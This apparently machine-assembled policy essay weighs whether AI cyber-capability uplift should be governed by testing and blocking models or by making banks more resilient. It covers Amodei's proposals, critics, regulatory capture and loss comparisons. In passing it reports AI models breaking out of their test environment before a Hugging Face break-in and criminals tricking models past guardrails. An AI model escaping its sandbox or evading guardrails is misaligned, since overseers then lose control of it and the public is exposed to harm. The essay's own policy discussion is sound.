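Capability uplift is a first-order governance concern if it is important enough to shape whether and how companies build and release models, and not only how banks defend themselves. Banning the release of a model because it writes exploits too well would mean treating uplift this way. Governments could instead leave developers to decide who gets access and concentrate on making banks harder to rob, for example by giving them a deadline for repairing flaws. They would then be treating uplift much as they treat forged cheques, as a matter for banks, software makers and the police.

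People who disagree about capability uplift are often answering different questions. Some ask whether it is real, some whether it leads to large harm, and some whether governing models is the best response. A banker might accept the evidence from RAND's runs with coding agents that novices can now complete attacks they used to fail, but still expect payment checks to stop most thefts. A regulator might expect large losses but think faster repairs would prevent more of them than any rule for AI developers.

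| Position | Is uplift real? | Does it lead to large harm? | Is governing models the best response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first | Yes | Yes, and soon | Yes, with tests and a power to block |
| Resilience first | Yes, within limits | It could, if institutions fail to adapt | Mostly no |
| Old weaknesses | Only a little | Little more than before | No, repair the basics |
| Open access | Yes, for both sides | Less if defenders have the same tools | Not if it shuts defenders out |
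| Suspicion of motives | Opinions vary | Opinions vary | Not on the developers' terms |

### Testing models and blocking the dangerous ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for progressively stronger controls during 2026. In June, after the release of Mythos Preview, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

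The November sequel explains why the developer is the place to intervene. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place", writes Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, while many thousands of firms run software that those models can attack. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants from an American law:

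- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or puts one to use internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, with a government power to block releases and also internal training or use;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, perhaps a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors;
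- some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

The main difficulty is that a law binds only companies within its jurisdiction. The Korean attacker mostly used a Chinese model. In July, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so blocking a release might delay criminals by about half a year, or longer for difficult exploits. In response, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and remote computing away from China, protecting models' parameters from theft, and cracking down on distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its output. These measures could lengthen the delay, but they would not affect models that anyone can already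 download. Half a year would still give most firms time to install a patch if one is available.

The power to block a model also depends on the quality of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a US government centre to test every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If developers released 12 models a year and the centre could test only four in time, two-thirds would reach the public without a completed test. The institute concludes that the rule would be only as binding as the centre's staff and tools allowed. This is a practical worry, because the tests published by Britain's AI Security Institute already lag behind the newest American models.

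Liccardo, a member of the US House of Representatives, doubts that even well-staffed testers could contain the risk. Regulators might require guardrails that stop an agent from emptying bank accounts, but a skilled criminal could still trick the model into ignoring them. This is a good objection to relying on safeguards alone, but a weaker one to holding a model back, because criminals could not then use it.

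Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that states should be free to go beyond a federal law, but calls even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company speeds up the race by competing at the front of it.

### Making institutions harder to attack

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They therefore want most defences to be downstream of the model, in mail filters, browsers, software patches and the institutions that criminals target. They also warn that keeping powerful models in a few hands creates single points of failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November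 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Whether restricting the best models would prevent more harm than checking payments depends largely on how easily attackers can replace a model they lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that fraud costs 21 billion dollars a year and AI is responsible for 4 billion of that. A payment check that stopped 10 per cent of all fraud would save 2.1 billion, and the bank would not need to know which fraudsters had used AI. If a restriction prevented only 5 per cent of AI's share, because most fraudsters switched to other models, it would save 200 million. If fraudsters had few other models to switch to, and the restriction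 prevented 80 per cent of AI's share, it would save 3.2 billion.

The autumn attacks support the resilience view, because the Korean attacker entered through neglected side systems that ordinary maintenance would have protected. But banks have been slow to do that maintenance, even though large ones already face detailed rules and regular inspections.

Some attackers have been slow to adopt agents, but the need for organisational change may slow defenders more, because attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. If so, slow adoption is not reassuring, because the people who need protection would be adopting agents more slowly than the attackers.

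Resilience and control over models can also support each other, since a delayed release gives defenders more time for repairs.

### Old weaknesses and new attackers

Many security specialists think attention to AI distracts from familiar security failures. Kevin Beaumont saw only standard techniques in the 2025 espionage campaign, and curl's lead maintainer was unimpressed by Mythos Preview.

Even if attackers use AI only to exploit old weaknesses, the added risk could still be large. Suppose banks own 1,000 neglected systems that anyone with enough time could enter. Without AI, attackers have time to break into ten of them a year, and with AI they have time to break into 100. An investigator would find an old weakness behind all 100 break-ins, but 90 of them would not have happened without AI.

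Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike blamed the Korean attacks on the banks' poor maintenance, but he also credited AI with everything the attacker was able to do. Both explanations can be true, because either better maintenance or the absence of AI might have prevented the same break-in.

Opinions also changed during 2026. RAND's researchers found no significant uplift from chatbots, but judged a month later that novices could now complete the same challenges with agents. Anthropic began to emphasise cheaper attacks more than new techniques. The sceptics therefore have a strong case about the remedy, since repairing the 1,000 systems in the example would prevent all 100 break-ins, but a much weaker case about marginal risk.

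### Giving defenders the same tools

Others object that criminals ignore the restrictions that defenders obey. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models also spread power over AI and let outsiders study how the models work. A bank can run an open model on its own computers, so it need not send customer data or private code to a supplier. European bankers complained that they could not try Mythos Preview, and the June restriction cut off American defenders too.

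A developer can widen access to a model by selling hosted access to more customers or by publishing its parameters, but it can later withdraw only the hosted access. The case for letting small banks and software vendors use the best models is therefore stronger than the case for publishing them, especially while open models remain much worse at difficult exploits.

More access would not necessarily lead to more fixes, either. Open-source maintainers who already have a backlog of vulnerability reports from Anthropic gain little from a tool that only finds flaws faster. They would gain more from a tool that also writes and tests fixes, or from money to hire someone to do that work.

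### Regulatory capture and the arsonists

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Sacks wrote that large laboratories could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that it would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If an audit cost $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

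Legislators can avoid much of that problem by exempting small developers, as California largely does. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. An exemption could leave out the kind of models attackers already use, while applying the rules to all such models would impose the costs Sacks describes.

Anthropic's own lobbying gives the charge some support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that the company gave lawmakers. The bill would limit when the government can block a model, override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. The November essay's proposals are less favourable to the company. It proposes federal rules that mostly set a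 minimum, which states could exceed, and a power to halt internal training as well as sales. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

A commercial motive is a reason to check a proposal's details, but it does not reduce the underlying risk. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks also disagrees about the risk, saying of fears about AI in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

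*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets injured parties sue, instead of requiring approval before release. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. The CyberCartel case shows one reason. The gang used models from at least three companies, so a bank that sued would have to show which model contributed to its loss and what that model's developer should have done differently. Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

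Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, is suspicious of the same companies for a different reason. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that he likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". He does not oppose collective safeguards, and Almazora's *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026) had reported in August that he was trying to unite American companies around a common approach to AI risk.

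The cost is real, but the largest published figure overstates AI's part in it. Banks already had to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers by 2035, but recent discoveries may force them to move sooner. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a rushed upgrade across the industry would cost 25 billion dollars and an orderly one about 12 billion (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*). Banks would have paid the 12 billion anyway, so rushing would add about 13 billion.

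*纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the bankers' complaints, adds that one bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the weaknesses that frontier laboratories had exposed. This supports Dimon's complaint because it suggests that banks cannot easily switch providers for this service.

The comparison with arson is unfair in one respect, since the flaws were in the software before any model found them. Anthropic also gave JPMorgan early access to Mythos Preview. According to 董, Amodei describes delaying Mythos as "pro-safety and commercially costly". But a flaw that nobody was likely to discover for ten years may not have needed urgent repair, and it does once models that can find it are on sale. If developers caused that urgency, there is a case for making them pay part of the repair costs, whatever their motives were.

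### Beside other AI risks

Amodei lists cyberattacks alongside biological weapons and the loss of control over AI systems. These risks differ greatly in how bad they could be, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how often they happen.

| Harm | Possible severity | Can people undo it? | Known cases involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | Ruinous for a victim, small for the economy | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time | Very many |
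| Break-in at one bank | Stolen money or customer records | Banks can refund money but cannot recall leaked data | Several in 2026 |
| Attack that stops payments across a region | Very large economic losses | Services can return, but confidence may take longer | None known |
| Biological attack | Mass deaths | No | None known |
| Loss of control over AI systems | From a contained incident to a lasting catastrophe | Perhaps not | Smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in |

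Fraud and single break-ins are far more common than the other harms and usually easier to repair, so trial and error is a reasonable way to manage them. A bank can study last month's thefts, change its checks, and tell within a year whether losses fell. Nobody can safely learn about engineered pandemics this way, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the worst outcome is mass death.

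The best reason to treat cyber skill as a first-order concern may be that it also contributes to some of the other risks, regardless of how much money criminals steal from banks. A model that is good at breaking into a bank may also be good at breaking out of its own test environment, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face break-in. With such a model's help, thieves could steal model parameters and run the stolen model without safeguards. Amodei gives the security of model parameters as one reason Anthropic postponed training its next model.

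Broken encryption is another way ordinary cyber risk could become much larger, because nearly all institutions depend on encryption. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it does not put deposits at risk now. A practical attack could expose many banks at once, and replacing the encryption afterwards would not protect messages that an attacker had already copied.

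### Many moderate losses or one catastrophe

Comparing expected annual losses is the simplest way to weigh frequent crimes against rare attacks. If criminals commit 4,000 extra thefts a year of 1 million dollars each, the loss is 4 billion dollars. An attack on the payment system that would cause 400 billion dollars in losses and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has the same expected annual loss. Investigators can count thefts, but the 1 per cent is a guess. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 400 million dollars, and if it is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 20 billion.

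The harm done by the same total loss can also depend on how it is spread and who bears it. If each of 100 banks with 5 billion euros of capital loses 50 million, they all survive. If one bank loses the whole 5 billion, it fails, and its customers and creditors may suffer as well. This is a reason to give a concentrated loss more weight than the same sum spread widely. Spreading the loss helps much less when the victims are people without savings to spare. Taking 10,000 dollars from each of 5,000 pensioners may do more harm than taking 50 million from one large bank.

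Moderate losses can therefore justify rules for the product itself, as they do for cars. Most fatal crashes kill only a few people, but governments set safety standards for every new car because the deaths add up. The comparison is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Better brakes make a driver safer even if other manufacturers ignore the standard, but restricting one developer's model does little to protect a bank if thieves can use another.

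Anthropic's draft bill focuses on catastrophes. It would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, so a large enough cyberattack would count the same as the other two. Anthropic's scaling policy, by contrast, has no threshold for cyber misuse.

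If the draft counts each incident separately, as California's law does, a model that helped thieves take $1 million from each of 2,000 firms would not meet the threshold, even though the total loss would be twice that amount. Romance and investment scams might not count, since deceiving a person into making a payment need not involve a cyberattack.

Legislators who wanted such losses to count could set a yearly threshold for the harm linked to each model. Reaching it could trigger stronger account checks or a review of the safeguards, which would be more proportionate than withdrawing the model. The harm would be hard to total, because victims rarely know which model a criminal used. A developer that looked hard for misuse would also report more of it than a careless one, so without independent investigators the rule would reward companies for not looking.
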